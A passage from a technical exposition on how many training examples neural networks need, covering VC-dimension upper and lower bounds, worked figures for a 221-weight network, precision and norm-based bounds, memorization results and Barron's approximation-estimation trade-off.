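A learner who does not know the right wiring can start with a larger network and look for a solution in which most weights are zero. Baum and Haussler account for this by also counting the ways to choose which connections remain, which only enlarges the logarithm in the bound. If the larger network has E′ connections, the condition becomes m ≥ (32W/ε)·ln(32NE′/ε), where W and N refer to the part that remains. To use 11 units and 210 connections out of a network with 100,000 connections, the learner needs about 1.39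 million examples, 2.4 times as many as if it knew the wiring. This number is enough only if training finds a solution that sparse.

### A number of examples that is too small

A lower bound on the number of examples follows from a lower bound on the VC dimension. With 10 hidden units and 20 real-valued inputs, the network can shatter any 200 points, as long as no 21 of them lie on the same hyperplane (the equivalent of a plane in 20 dimensions).

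To see why, take any labelling of the 200 points. At most 100 of them have the rarer label, and we can divide these into five groups of at most 20. For each group, some hyperplane passes through all its points and none of the other points. Two hidden units can mark out a thin slice around this hyperplane, one switching on at each face. If the output unit gives them weights +1 and −1, together they contribute 1 inside the slice and 0 outside. Five slices use all ten hidden units, and the output unit gives the rarer label to inputs in any of the slices and the other label to the rest. For k hidden units and n inputs, the same construction shatters 2⌊k/2⌋n points, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down.

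So the VC dimension of the network lies between 200 and about 2,170. If the inputs are binary, many of them share hyperplanes, and this construction does not apply directly. Baum and Haussler cite a result showing that the VC dimension in that case is at least kn/4, which is 50 for the example.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, turned a VC dimension into a number of examples that no learner can do without. For ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner that succeeds on all targets in the class and all distributions needs at least

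(VCdim − 1)/(32ε)

examples. This holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power, and even if it may return functions outside the class.

The proof constructs a distribution that makes learning hard. Take a shattered set of 200 points and let ε = 0.1. One point gets probability 1 − 8ε = 0.2, and the other 199 share the remaining 0.8 equally. A sample of 62 examples contains about 50 draws from the 199 rare points, so it usually misses more than half of them. Because the network shatters the set, every labelling of the missing points is possible, and the averaging argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem shows that the learner is wrong on half of them on average over targets. Its expected error is therefore at least 0.2. If the learner gets the common point right, its error is at most 0.8, so for some target the error must exceed 0.1 with probability at least 1/7.

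With a VC dimension of 200, the formula gives (200 − 1)/3.2, or about 62 examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues also mention a variant for expected error. If the sample has fewer than (VCdim − 1)/(2eε) examples, which is 366 for this network, then for every learner there is a target and a distribution on which its expected error is at least ε.

### From 62 to 577,500

Baum and Haussler suggested a rule of thumb between these limits. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a network needs about W/ε examples, so 90% accuracy requires about ten times as many examples as weights. For 221 weights, the rule gives 2,210 examples. Bernard Widrow, an early neural-network researcher, had proposed the same rule in 1987, and Baum and Haussler wrote that it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

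The table compares these figures with others for the same network, all at ε = 0.1.

| Result | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any learner | 62 | worst distribution and target, δ ≤ 0.01 |
| Lower bound on average error | 366 | worst distribution and target |
| Rule of thumb, W/ε | 2,210 | no guarantee |
| Counting bound | 12,300 | 8-bit weights, no training errors, δ = 0.01 |
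| Growth-function bound | 62,200 | real weights, no training errors, δ = 0.01 |
| Baum and Haussler's proof with δ = 0.01 | 412,000 | real weights, up to 5% training error |
| Baum and Haussler's stated condition | 577,500 | real weights, up to 5% training error, δ below 10^(−143) |

The largest figure is more than 9,000 times the smallest, mostly because of two constants. The upper bound contains a factor of 32 and the lower bound a factor of 1/32, which together account for a ratio of 1,024. Neither constant was carefully optimized, and Baum and Haussler thought the true values were probably closer to 1. If both were 1, the range would run from about 2,000 to 18,000, with the rule of thumb near the bottom, but no theorem mentioned here establishes that narrower range.

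This range is too wide for the theorems to give a good estimate of how much data to collect. With fewer than 62 examples, no learner can guarantee success on every distribution, but it may still do well on an easy one. If D gives all its probability to a single input, one example is enough. A sample of 577,500 is enough for every distribution, including those that don't arise in practice. The theorems are more useful for working out how the worst-case requirement changes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both ends of the range double when ε halves and roughly double when the hidden layer's width doubles.

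For some simpler classes, the upper and lower bounds are much closer together. A conjunction of 20 binary variables needed at most 266 examples by the counting bound, and the lower-bound theorem that Baum and Haussler use gives a minimum of 41 at the same ε and δ. Most of those 41 are needed just to reach 99% confidence.

In *Sample Size Requirements For Feedforward Neural Networks*, Turmon and Fine tried to get realistic figures by using the data. They noted that for a VC dimension of 50 and ε = 0.1, a standard bound on the gap between training and true error gives 68,000 examples, orders of magnitude more than practitioners used. Their own method estimates how strongly the errors of different weight settings are correlated on the sample, because settings that make nearly the same mistakes add little to the risk of a misleading fit. In simulations with a single threshold unit and uniformly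 distributed inputs, about 5.4d/ε examples were enough for a network with d weights and no training errors. For 221 weights and ε = 0.1, that would be about 11,900 examples, but the simulations did not include hidden layers, and the method is an unproven heuristic approximation.

Theorists have since found the best possible dependence on VC dimension, up to a constant. A learner that returns any function in the class that fits the sample needs at most order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where d is now the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives a different learner that avoids the factor log(1/ε) and so matches the lower bound. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) proves the same for bagging, a common method that trains on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic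 PAC Learning* (2026) notes that the factor is unavoidable in general for learners that must return a function from the class, as someone training a single network does. At ε = 0.1 the factor is only about 2 or 3, so removing it barely narrows the range in the table.

### Why depth enters

Baum and Haussler's bound has no term for the number of layers because a threshold unit outputs only one bit. Once we fix the bits that the earlier units produce on the sample, those units' weights have no further effect, and a later unit adds only its own weights to the exponent. The VC dimension of threshold networks is therefore at most of order W·log W at any depth. The logarithmic factor can't be removed in general, because Maass and Sakurai constructed threshold networks that reach this order.

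A ReLU outputs a number instead of a bit. Even if we fix which ReLUs in the earlier layers are on and which are off for each of the m inputs, the number that arrives at a unit in layer i still varies with all the weights in layers 1 to i, as a polynomial of degree at most i. Warren proved that M polynomials of degree D in W variables have at most 2(2eMD/W)^W different sign patterns. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019) counted labellings by applying this lemma to each layer and multiplying the resulting bounds. The exponent for each layer is the number of weights up to and including that layer, so weights near the input are counted many times.

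For L layers, the exponents can add up to as much as W·L, and the VC dimension is at most of order WL·log W. In the 221-weight network, the exponents for the two layers total 221 with threshold units (210 + 11) and 431 with hidden ReLUs (210 + 221). The paper's formulas give upper bounds on the VC dimension of about 2,093 for the threshold network and 4,148 for the ReLU network.

Bartlett and colleagues also constructed ReLU networks with a VC dimension of order WL·log(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly the best possible. The construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. For example, a table of 1,000 rows and 10 columns, with an arbitrary 0 or 1 in each cell, can be stored in 1,000 weights by writing each row as a 10-digit binary fraction. Given a row and a column as input, the network selects the row's weight, extracts its digits over successive layers, and outputs the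 digit for the column. In the simplest version, this takes 53 layers and 1,322 parameters. Because the weights can store any such table, the network shatters all 10,000 cells, and its VC dimension is more than seven times its parameter count.

Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, earlier used n weights of n digits each to shatter n² points. Their network has 19n − 13 weights and combines threshold units with linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. The VC dimension is at most of order W for a network of linear units alone and W·log W for one of threshold units alone, but a network that combines them can reach order W². The result also holds for sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, because a sigmoid unit behaves almost like a threshold unit when its weights are large and is nearly linear over the range it uses when they are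 very small. The best upper bound they cite for sigmoid networks is of order W⁴, which left a large gap between the upper and lower bounds.

With n = 1,024, the construction gives a network with about 19,500 weights that can compute every Boolean function of 20 bits. The rule of thumb would give 195,000 examples for 10% error, but the no-free-lunch theorem rules out such a guarantee for any sample of up to 524,287 examples. The rule fails because about a thousand of the weights hold 1,024 bits each, so the network can store far more than the number of weights suggests.

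The quadratic result also depends on depth, because the network needs more layers to extract more digits. In *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir showed that with a fixed number of layers, the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only as W·log W. The VC dimension of a shallow ReLU network is therefore still close to proportional to its parameter count.

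Similar bounds now exist for transformers, the networks used in large language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position of an input sequence and passes information between positions through a mechanism called attention. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a simplified version in which attention selects only the highest-scoring positions. For input length T, it proves an upper bound of order LW·log(TW) and a nearly matching lower bound. With a million weights, increasing the input length from a thousand tokens to a million raises the upper bound by only a third.

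Practical transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions with weights computed from exponentials. The exponentials bring back the difficulties of sigmoid units. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for a fixed architecture of this kind, the VC dimension grows at most as the fourth power of the input length. They also constructed transformers for which it grows at least linearly. The dependence on length could therefore be much stronger than the logarithmic dependence found for the simplified version.

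### Worst cases and real data

The lower bounds in this theory depend on arbitrary labellings of shattered points, but the compression results of Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real datasets are usually far more regular.

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro tested how far typical performance differs from the worst case. They trained single-unit networks with 50 inputs on two versions of one rule. In the binary version, the label was 1 if more than half the inputs were 1. In the real-valued version, the inputs lay between 0 and 1 and the label was 1 if their sum exceeded 25. They trained 20 networks at each sample size from 40 to 500, discarded the few that failed to fit the sample, and tested the rest on 2,048 new examples.

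The network and its VC dimension were the same for binary and real-valued inputs, but the error fell at different rates. With binary inputs, a curve that fell exponentially with the number of examples m fitted the results better than the 1/m of the worst-case theory. With real-valued inputs, 1/m fitted better, and the errors were within a small constant factor of one of the theoretical bounds. Harder versions of both tasks, on networks with 26 inputs and three hidden units, showed a similar difference, although Cohn and Tesauro were less sure of the exponential fit there. VC theory was therefore a fair guide to how error fell on some ordinary tasks and much too pessimistic on others, and knowing the VC dimension was not enough to tell which was which.

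In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) help explain the difference by pointing out that the worst-case theory lets the bad distribution change with the sample size. In the lower-bound proof above, for example, the probability of the rare points depends on ε, so a learner aiming for a smaller error faces a different distribution. In practice, the source of the data usually stays the same as the sample grows. For any fixed distribution, the error may fall exponentially even if the worst case over all distributions falls only as 1/m.

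*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2021) proves that, when functions in the class can achieve arbitrarily small error, every class with at least three functions has one of three best possible rates at which error falls with the number of examples m: exponential, 1/m, or arbitrarily slow. Any finite class has the exponential rate. Thresholds on the real line have the rate 1/m, because for every learner there is some distribution on which it does no better. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the classification to noisy labels, where there are four possible rates.

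These rates do not give a sample size, because they hold only up to constants that depend on the unknown distribution. With 8-bit weights, the 221-weight network is a finite class, so its error must eventually fall exponentially as the sample grows. The simple proof uses the smallest non-zero error of any function in the class. If the inputs are 20 random bits and some setting of the weights is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, the proof guarantees nothing until the sample reaches about 1.3 billion examples. A more informative approach for a particular problem is to train the network on samples of increasing size and measure its error on new data, as Cohn and Tesauro did.

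## Checking the precision and size of the weights

Networks of threshold units or ReLUs have a finite VC dimension even if their weights have unlimited precision. But if the activation function, which a unit applies to its weighted sum, is a sine, a rule with only one real-valued weight can have an infinite VC dimension. Its parameter count then doesn't indicate how many examples it needs.

### One weight that fits any labels

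A rule with one parameter, ω, outputs 1 when sin(ωx) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. To give the inputs 2, 4 and 8 the labels 1, 0 and 1, we can set ω = 5π/16, which makes ωx equal to 0.625π, 1.25π and 2.5π. The sine is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and then repeats, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 1.

We can get any other labels by choosing the binary digits of ω/π. For example, 5/16 is 0.0101 in binary. Multiplying it by 2, 4 or 8 moves the first, second or third digit to the place just before the point. If that digit is 0, the whole part is even and the sine is positive. If it is 1, the whole part is odd and the sine is negative. The first three digits are therefore the labels with 0 and 1 exchanged, and the final 1 keeps ωx away from the zeros of the sine. Setting ω to each of the eight odd multiples of π/16 between 0 and π produces all eight labellings.

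For the m inputs 2, 4, …, 2^m, the same recipe works with m + 1 digits. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no sample size guarantees learning under every distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this class to warn against confusing VC dimension with parameter count. Limiting the size of the weight doesn't make the VC dimension finite, because ω never exceeds π here. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the same inputs to prove a similar result for a square wave, with a weight vector of length 1.

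The inputs have to be suitable. For example, *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) points out that sin(ωx) cannot have the signs + + + − + on five evenly spaced inputs. If ωx increases by v at each step, the sines on either side of an input add up to 2·cos(v) times the sine at that input. So cos(v) would have to be positive to produce the signs around the second input and negative to produce those around the fourth.

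The single parameter ω needs one digit for each label. If ω has only b bits, there are at most 2^b rules, and they shatter at most b inputs. By the counting bound, a sine rule with a 1,768-bit ω needs about 12,300 examples, the same as the 221-weight network with 8 bits per weight.

### Networks of fixed size that approximate everything

*Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) calls a finite set of activation functions superexpressive if a network that uses them, and whose size depends only on the number of inputs, can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy by changing only the weights. It proves that sine and arcsine together are superexpressive.

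The proof is easiest to follow for another of Yarotsky's examples, which combines a smooth function such as the sine with a unit that rounds down. Rounding divides the inputs into N small cells and numbers each cell with a whole number n. The smooth function turns n into a number a_n. For a suitable weight, a_1, …, a_N are rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless every coefficient is zero. The network then multiplies each a_n by a weight s and keeps the fractional part. As s varies, the list of N fractional parts comes arbitrarily close to every list of N numbers between 0 and 1. A single value of s can therefore store the target's approximate value in every cell.

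With 1,000 cells and an accuracy of 0.01, at least 50^1,000 lists of values need different weight settings, so the weights must hold at least 5,640 bits in total. Yarotsky notes that the complexity is hidden in the choice of weights and that computing s is infeasible in practice even for fairly small N.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) work out how large the weights become in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*. They number the cells with whole numbers that share no factors, then use the Chinese remainder theorem to find one large number that leaves the code for a cell's value as the remainder when divided by that cell's number. For example, 11 stores the codes 2 for cell 3 and 1 for cell 5, because it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5. For a function of D inputs with bounded slope, the largest weight has at most order ε^(−2D)·log(1/ε)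 bits. With one input, height and slope at most 1, and ε = 0.1, their formula allows a weight of up to about 1,390 bits, while a plain table of the same 20 cell values takes 120 bits.

Yarotsky also proves that the usual activations, including ReLU, tanh and the standard sigmoid, are not superexpressive. A fixed network of such units with one input can change sign only a limited number of times, whatever its weights, so it cannot approximate continuous functions that change sign more often to arbitrary accuracy. These networks can still store many bits in each weight, as in the ReLU constructions with large VC dimension.

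### Memorising more examples than there are weights

To memorise n examples, a network must be able to fit any labels on them. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that order n^(2/3) parameters are enough if the inputs are not too close together relative to their spread. By its calculations, 0.7 million parameters are enough for a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4.5 million are enough for 15.8 million labelled regions of photographs in 600 classes. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reduced the number to about √n, ignoring logarithms. This is nearly the smallest possible, because a ReLU network with W weights has a VC dimension of at most order W².

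In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2023) reply to Park and colleagues with a counting argument. There are 2^n ways to assign binary labels to n examples. If the number of weights is o(n), meaning it grows more slowly than n, and each weight has a fixed number of bits, the weights have only 2^(o(n)) possible settings. For large enough n, the network therefore cannot produce most of the labellings.

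The same count applies to Park and colleagues' two examples. Arbitrary labels for a million photographs in 1,000 classes contain about 10 million bits, so storing them in 0.7 million parameters takes at least 14 bits per parameter. 8-bit weights are therefore too small, but 32-bit weights are not ruled out. The labels for the 15.8 million regions contain about 146 million bits, or 32.4 bits per parameter, so even 32-bit weights fall slightly short on these rounded figures.

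Vardi and colleagues had already determined the trade-off between the number of weights and their precision, up to logarithmic factors. Their network's √n weights have about √n bits each, or about n bits in total. More generally, a network with B-bit weights can memorise n examples using about n/B weights, for B up to √n. Conversely, the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights of B bits is at most of order WB + W·log W, where the second term accounts for describing the wiring. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) extends the limited-precision construction to transformers.

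### Counting total bits

The practical rule is to count bits instead of weights. The total is W times the bits per weight, plus the bits that specify any wiring the learner has to choose. This total times ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the counting bound.

Storing a weight of size c to accuracy η takes about log₂(c/η) bits (Holler and Morina, 2026, *On the growth of the parameters of a class of approximating ReLU neural networks*). Deeper networks can need more accurate weights, because later layers can magnify rounding errors from earlier ones. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) proves that if the inputs are bounded and all weights are below a fixed limit, order L bits per weight are enough to keep the outputs of an L-layer network nearly unchanged, ignoring logarithmic factors. A 100-layer construction may therefore need about ten times as many bits per weight as a 10-layer one.

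For some activations, a network with finitely many weights has a finite VC dimension, however precise the weights are. Usvyatsov (2019), in *On Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, describes a large family of these activations using o-minimality, a notion of tameness from logic. An activation is tame in this sense if every set of real numbers definable from it with arithmetic and inequalities consists of finitely many points and intervals. ReLU, tanh and the exponential function are tame. Sine is tame on a bounded interval but not on the whole real line, where it has infinitely many separate zeros.

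Karpinski and Macintyre, and later Johnson and Laskowski in a more general setting, proved that for a tame network with W weights, the number of labellings of m inputs grows at most in proportion to m^W. From their result, Usvyatsov derives a sample size of order (W/ε²)·log(W/ε²), plus a term for δ. The constant in this bound has to depend on the network, because some tame networks have a VC dimension of order W² and therefore need order W² examples at a fixed ε, by the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. The bound therefore describes how the sample size for one network grows as ε shrinks, but does not justify a rule of W·log W examples for every network.

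### Margins

Counting bits treats weights of 0.001 and 1,000 alike if they take the same storage. But the size of the weights can matter more than their number, as Peter Bartlett proved in the late 1990s for networks that classify by the sign of a real-valued output. His result applies when a network has large margins on most of its training examples, where the margin is how far the output lies from zero on the correct side.

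Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension at a scale γ. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every way while keeping each output at least γ above or below a reference value for that input. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a true error below

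(fraction of the sample with margin below γ) + √[(2/m)·(d·ln(50em/d)·log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ))],

where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16, and examples with the wrong sign count as having a margin below γ.

If a network has n inputs, one hidden layer, and output weights whose absolute values add up to at most A, its fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is of order A²n/γ², up to logarithms, however many hidden units it has. This follows from the same random draw that proves Barron's theorem. About A²/γ² randomly drawn hidden units reproduce the output to within a small multiple of γ on most of the inputs, so the remaining units add little at that scale.

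For the 221-weight network, suppose the output weights are all +1 or −1 and the threshold lies halfway between two whole numbers. Then A = 10, every correct output has a margin of at least 1/2, and A²n/γ² is 8,000, far more than 221. With 10,000 hidden units and the same A and γ, W rises to 220,001 but A²n/γ² is still 8,000. The bound based on weight size is therefore better only when the network is large and its total weight is small. The constants in the error bound are also large. With d = 100 and δ = 0.01, its second term falls to 0.1 only after about 11 million examples.

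### Rademacher complexity

Many later bounds measure how well a class can fit random noise. Give each of the m inputs a random sign σᵢ, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of the class H on these inputs is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ) ].

If H contains a single function, the signs cancel on average and R(H) is 0. If the functions have outputs of ±1 and H shatters the inputs, some function in H matches every sign and R(H) is 1. On average, the largest gap between true and training loss over the class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

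For linear functions w·x with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B, the best w points in the direction of Σ σᵢxᵢ. R(H) is then M/m times the expected length of that sum. The products of different terms average to zero, so the expected squared length is at most mB². R(H) is therefore at most MB/√m, a bound that does not depend on the number of weights.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove a similar bound for ReLU networks with L layers:

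R(H) ≤ B·(√(2L·ln 2) + 1)·M₁·M₂···M_L / √m.

B is again the largest input length, and M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). This bound has a factor of roughly √L where an earlier one had 2^L. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) removes the √L in most cases.

The bound still contains the product of norms, which Golowich and colleagues show is generally unavoidable. With ten layers, B = 1 and every norm equal to 1, about 2,230 examples bring the bound down to 0.1. If every norm is 2, the product is 1,024 and reaching 0.1 takes 2.3 billion examples.

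### Distance from the initial weights

The norms of ordinary networks are much larger than 2. Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, note that training usually starts from random weights that give a layer of width k a Frobenius norm of about √k, or 32 for k = 1,000. Their bound also works with each layer's distance from its initial weights instead of from zero.

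Their method counts the bits in an approximate description. A random function approximately describes h if, at every input x, its expected value is h(x) and its variance is at most 1. The approximate description length of a class is a number of bits enough to write down such a random function for any h in the class. Averaging 1/ε² independent descriptions reduces the typical error to ε and multiplies the number of bits by 1/ε². A class with approximate description length n then needs order n/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

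For networks with a fixed number of layers of width k, this gives a bound of order kR²/ε² examples, where R is an upper limit on each layer's Frobenius norm. The bound assumes sigmoid units or a smooth version of the ReLU, and layers that stretch no vector by more than a constant factor. With k = 1,000 and R = 32, kR² is about a million, the same as the number of weights in a layer, so the bound is no better than counting parameters. If R instead limits each layer's distance from its initial weights, and training moves each layer by only 3, kR² is 9,000. The initial weights add nothing to the description because the learner fixes them before seeing the data.

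In *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023), Magen and Shamir asked whether such a bound could not depend on the width k. They studied functions f(Wx), where f has bounded slope and the matrix W lies within Frobenius distance R of a fixed matrix W₀. If W₀ is zero, a number of examples exponential in R²/ε² is enough at any width. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is of order 100. If W₀ is not zero, no bound independent of width holds in general, even if W₀ stretches vectors very little.

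Magen and Shamir prove a better result for networks with one hidden layer that apply the same smooth activation to each unit separately. Their bound is independent of width and polynomial in R and 1/ε for any W₀ that stretches vectors by at most a constant factor. They leave open whether the activation has to be smooth. A small distance from initialisation is therefore useful evidence only when considered together with the architecture and activation.

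### Small networks with large weights

Replacing a parameter count with a norm can make a good argument much worse. For example, a ReLU can compute the AND of two bits as the positive part of x + y − 1, using two weights of 1. A layer of ten such gates has a Frobenius norm of at least √20, so ten layers have a norm product of at least 3.2 million. The bound by Golowich and colleagues grows with the square of this product, so it requires about 10 trillion times as many examples as it would if each layer had a norm of 1. The counting bound for these 100 gates requires only thousands of examples for 10% error. Wei and colleagues note this exponential growth with depth and avoid it for circuits by using a different measure of stability, as part of what they call statistically meaningful approximation.

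Small networks may also need large weights. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and size of the weights in memorization*, observe that standard ways to memorise data with few units lead to much larger weights than necessary. Holler and Morina study networks that approximate smooth functions. They prove that in a slightly modified version of one efficient ReLU construction, the largest weight grows at most polynomially with width and depth. For a classical construction with one hidden layer of logistic or Gaussian units, they find a target for which the weights grow at least exponentially, though they note that other weights might give the same accuracy without growing so fast.

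If the weights grow polynomially with the size of the network, the bit count rises only slightly, since a weight of 1,000 takes only about ten more bits than a weight of 1 at the same accuracy. A norm bound can rise much more, because it multiplies the norms of the layers, and one weight of 1,000 in each of ten layers makes that product at least 10^30. If the weights grow exponentially, both the bit count and the norm bound become large, with the number of bits per weight growing in proportion to the size of the network.

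### What to report alongside W

A counting argument should state the bits per weight, the activation, and the bits for any wiring that the learner had to choose. To find the bits per weight, one can round the constructed weights as coarsely as possible while the network still computes the target to the required accuracy. The bound covers the network that the learner returns only if the learner searches networks with the same precision. In the running example, the full description is 221 weights of 8 bits each, threshold units and fixed wiring, for a total of 1,768 bits.

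An argument based on weight size should give the depth, the largest input length, each layer's norm or distance from its initial weights, and the fraction of training examples below a stated margin. Norms are uninformative without margins, because multiplying the output weights by ten makes their norm and the margins ten times larger without changing any prediction.

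## Choosing a network size for a limited amount of data

The 221-weight network needs only about 12,300 examples because it can compute so few functions. For the same reason, it can closely approximate few target functions, as the result of Kůrková and Sanguineti implies. The best network size for a given amount of data minimises the sum of the approximation and estimation errors.

### Barron's trade-off

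Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, put both errors into one formula for networks with one hidden layer. The target f takes d inputs between −1 and 1. The labels lie in a known interval and may be noisy, as long as they average to f(x) at each input x. C is the constant from Barron's 1993 theorem, which is large when high-frequency waves make up much of the target. Among networks with n smooth hidden units and suitably limited weights, the learner returns the one with the smallest squared error on m examples. Its expected squared error on new inputs is then at most of order

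C²/n + (n·d/m)·log m.

The term C²/n is the approximation error from the 1993 theorem. The other term is the estimation error, which comes from counting the bits needed to describe the network. The network has n(d + 2) + 1 parameters, which is 221 for 20 inputs and 10 hidden units. Barron rounds each parameter to a grid just fine enough that the rounding adds little to the approximation error. Each parameter then takes order log m bits, so the network takes order n·d·log m bits. Dividing this by m gives the estimation term, as in the Occam bound.

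Adding hidden units lowers C²/n and raises the estimation term in proportion to n. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

n = C·√(m/(d·log m)).

The squared error is then of order C·√((d/m)·log m).

For example, if C and the unstated constants are all 1, then with 20 inputs and 19,800 examples, (d/m)·log m is 0.01 and the best width is 10 hidden units, which gives the 221-parameter network.

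| Hidden units | Parameters | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 111 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 221 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 441 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1,101 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

A width that is wrong by a factor of two raises the sum by only a quarter, so the choice does not have to be precise. But an error of 0.2 is not impressive, because when C is 1, always predicting f(0) has a squared error of at most 1.

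Reducing the sum of the two error terms to 0.01 takes 200 hidden units and about 13.1 million examples, or roughly 3,000 examples per parameter, compared with 90 in the table's best case. The old rule of thumb, W/ε examples for W weights, still describes the estimation term up to a logarithmic factor. But W must grow in proportion to 1/ε to keep the approximation error down, so the number of examples grows as 1/ε².

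A parameter-count argument avoids this growth because it assumes that a network of fixed size has no approximation error. The squared error then falls as 1/m, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

The best width, n, depends on C, which the learner rarely knows. Barron proves that the learner can choose n from the data. For each width, the learner adds a penalty to the training error, and it keeps the network with the lowest total. The penalty is proportional to the number of bits in the network's description divided by m. The expected error has the same order as if the learner had known the best width.

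Another way to choose a size is to train networks of several sizes and compare them on held-out examples. The earlier bound for a finite class applies here, with the trained networks as the class. For ten classifiers, 1,520 held-out examples are enough to pick one whose error rate is within 0.1 of the best of the ten, with 99% confidence. This number does not depend on how large the networks are.

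Neither method helps if C is very large, as it can be when d is large. The data requirement grows somewhat faster than C², so if C were 1,000 instead of 1, reaching an error of 0.2 would take about 49 billion examples instead of 19,800.

The learner also has to adjust the hidden units to the target. Barron shows that when a method fixes n functions in advance and learns only how to add them up, its squared approximation error on the worst target in the class falls no faster than n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold with 20 inputs takes 10 billion times as many functions.

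### Smooth and composed targets

The same balancing works when we know only that the target has r derivatives. A network with W weights can approximate such a target with a uniform error of about W^(−r/d), so its squared error is about W^(−2r/d). The estimation error is about W/m. Up to constants and logarithms, these two errors are equal when W = m^(d/(2r+d)), which gives a squared error of order m^(−2r/(2r+d)).

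With a million examples of a target function that has two derivatives, a network needs about 100 weights if the target has 2 inputs, and its error is 0.0001. If the target has 20 inputs, the network needs 100,000 weights and its error is 0.1. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method has a better rate over all targets of this smoothness. According to *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023), several network designs reach Stone's rate, but they still suffer from the curse of dimensionality without further assumptions.

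*Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) proved faster rates for targets composed of simpler functions. If each function in the composition has at most t inputs and r ≥ 1 derivatives, the squared error of a suitable deep network is at most of order m^(−2r/(2r+t))·log³ m, with t in the exponent instead of d.

For the tree of 19 two-input functions described earlier, with two derivatives each, the exponent is −2/3. Without the logarithmic factor, a million examples would give an error of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for an arbitrary smooth target. However, log³ m is about 2,600, which raises the bound to 0.26. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithmic factor is probably an artefact of the proof, and shows that the rest of the rate is the best possible for this class of targets.

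Rough functions slow the rate because they magnify errors in their inputs. The square root, for example, is infinitely steep at zero. Taking the square root of the tree's output changes the rate's exponent from −2/3 to −1/2.

Part of the improvement comes from the network's ability to adapt to the composition. Schmidt-Hieber compares the network with wavelet methods, which add up localised waves of fixed shape. If the target is an unknown function of the sum of 20 inputs, with bounded slope, the network's error shrinks as n^(−2/3) with the number of examples n, and the wavelets' error shrinks at best as n^(−1/11). Ignoring logarithmic factors, these rates give errors of 0.0001 for the network and 0.28 for wavelets at a million examples.

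These rates hold only for sparse networks, in which most weights are exactly zero. The total number of parameters can exceed the sample size, but the number of non-zero parameters must be of order m^(t/(2r+t))·log m. For the tree and a million examples, that is about 1,400 non-zero parameters if we again set the constants to 1. A fully connected network with 14 layers of 100 units has about 140,000 weights, so the learner would have to set 99% of them to zero. The estimation error then depends mainly on the remaining 1%, as in the Occam bound for sparse networks.

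Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so the theorem does not cover most networks in use. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether the usual penalties on weight size would give the same result. The right number of non-zero weights also depends on r and t, which the learner usually has to guess.

The theorem includes a term for imperfect training. Let Δ be the expected gap between the training error of the returned network and the lowest training error in the class. If Δ is larger than the rate above, the upper and lower bounds on the true error are both proportional to Δ. More data then helps only if it also reduces Δ.

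### Statistically meaningful approximation

Barron and Schmidt-Hieber both limit the number of active parameters according to the sample size, but practitioners often use much wider networks than the target function needs because extra width makes training easier. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had 60 million parameters and was trained on only 1.2 million photographs.

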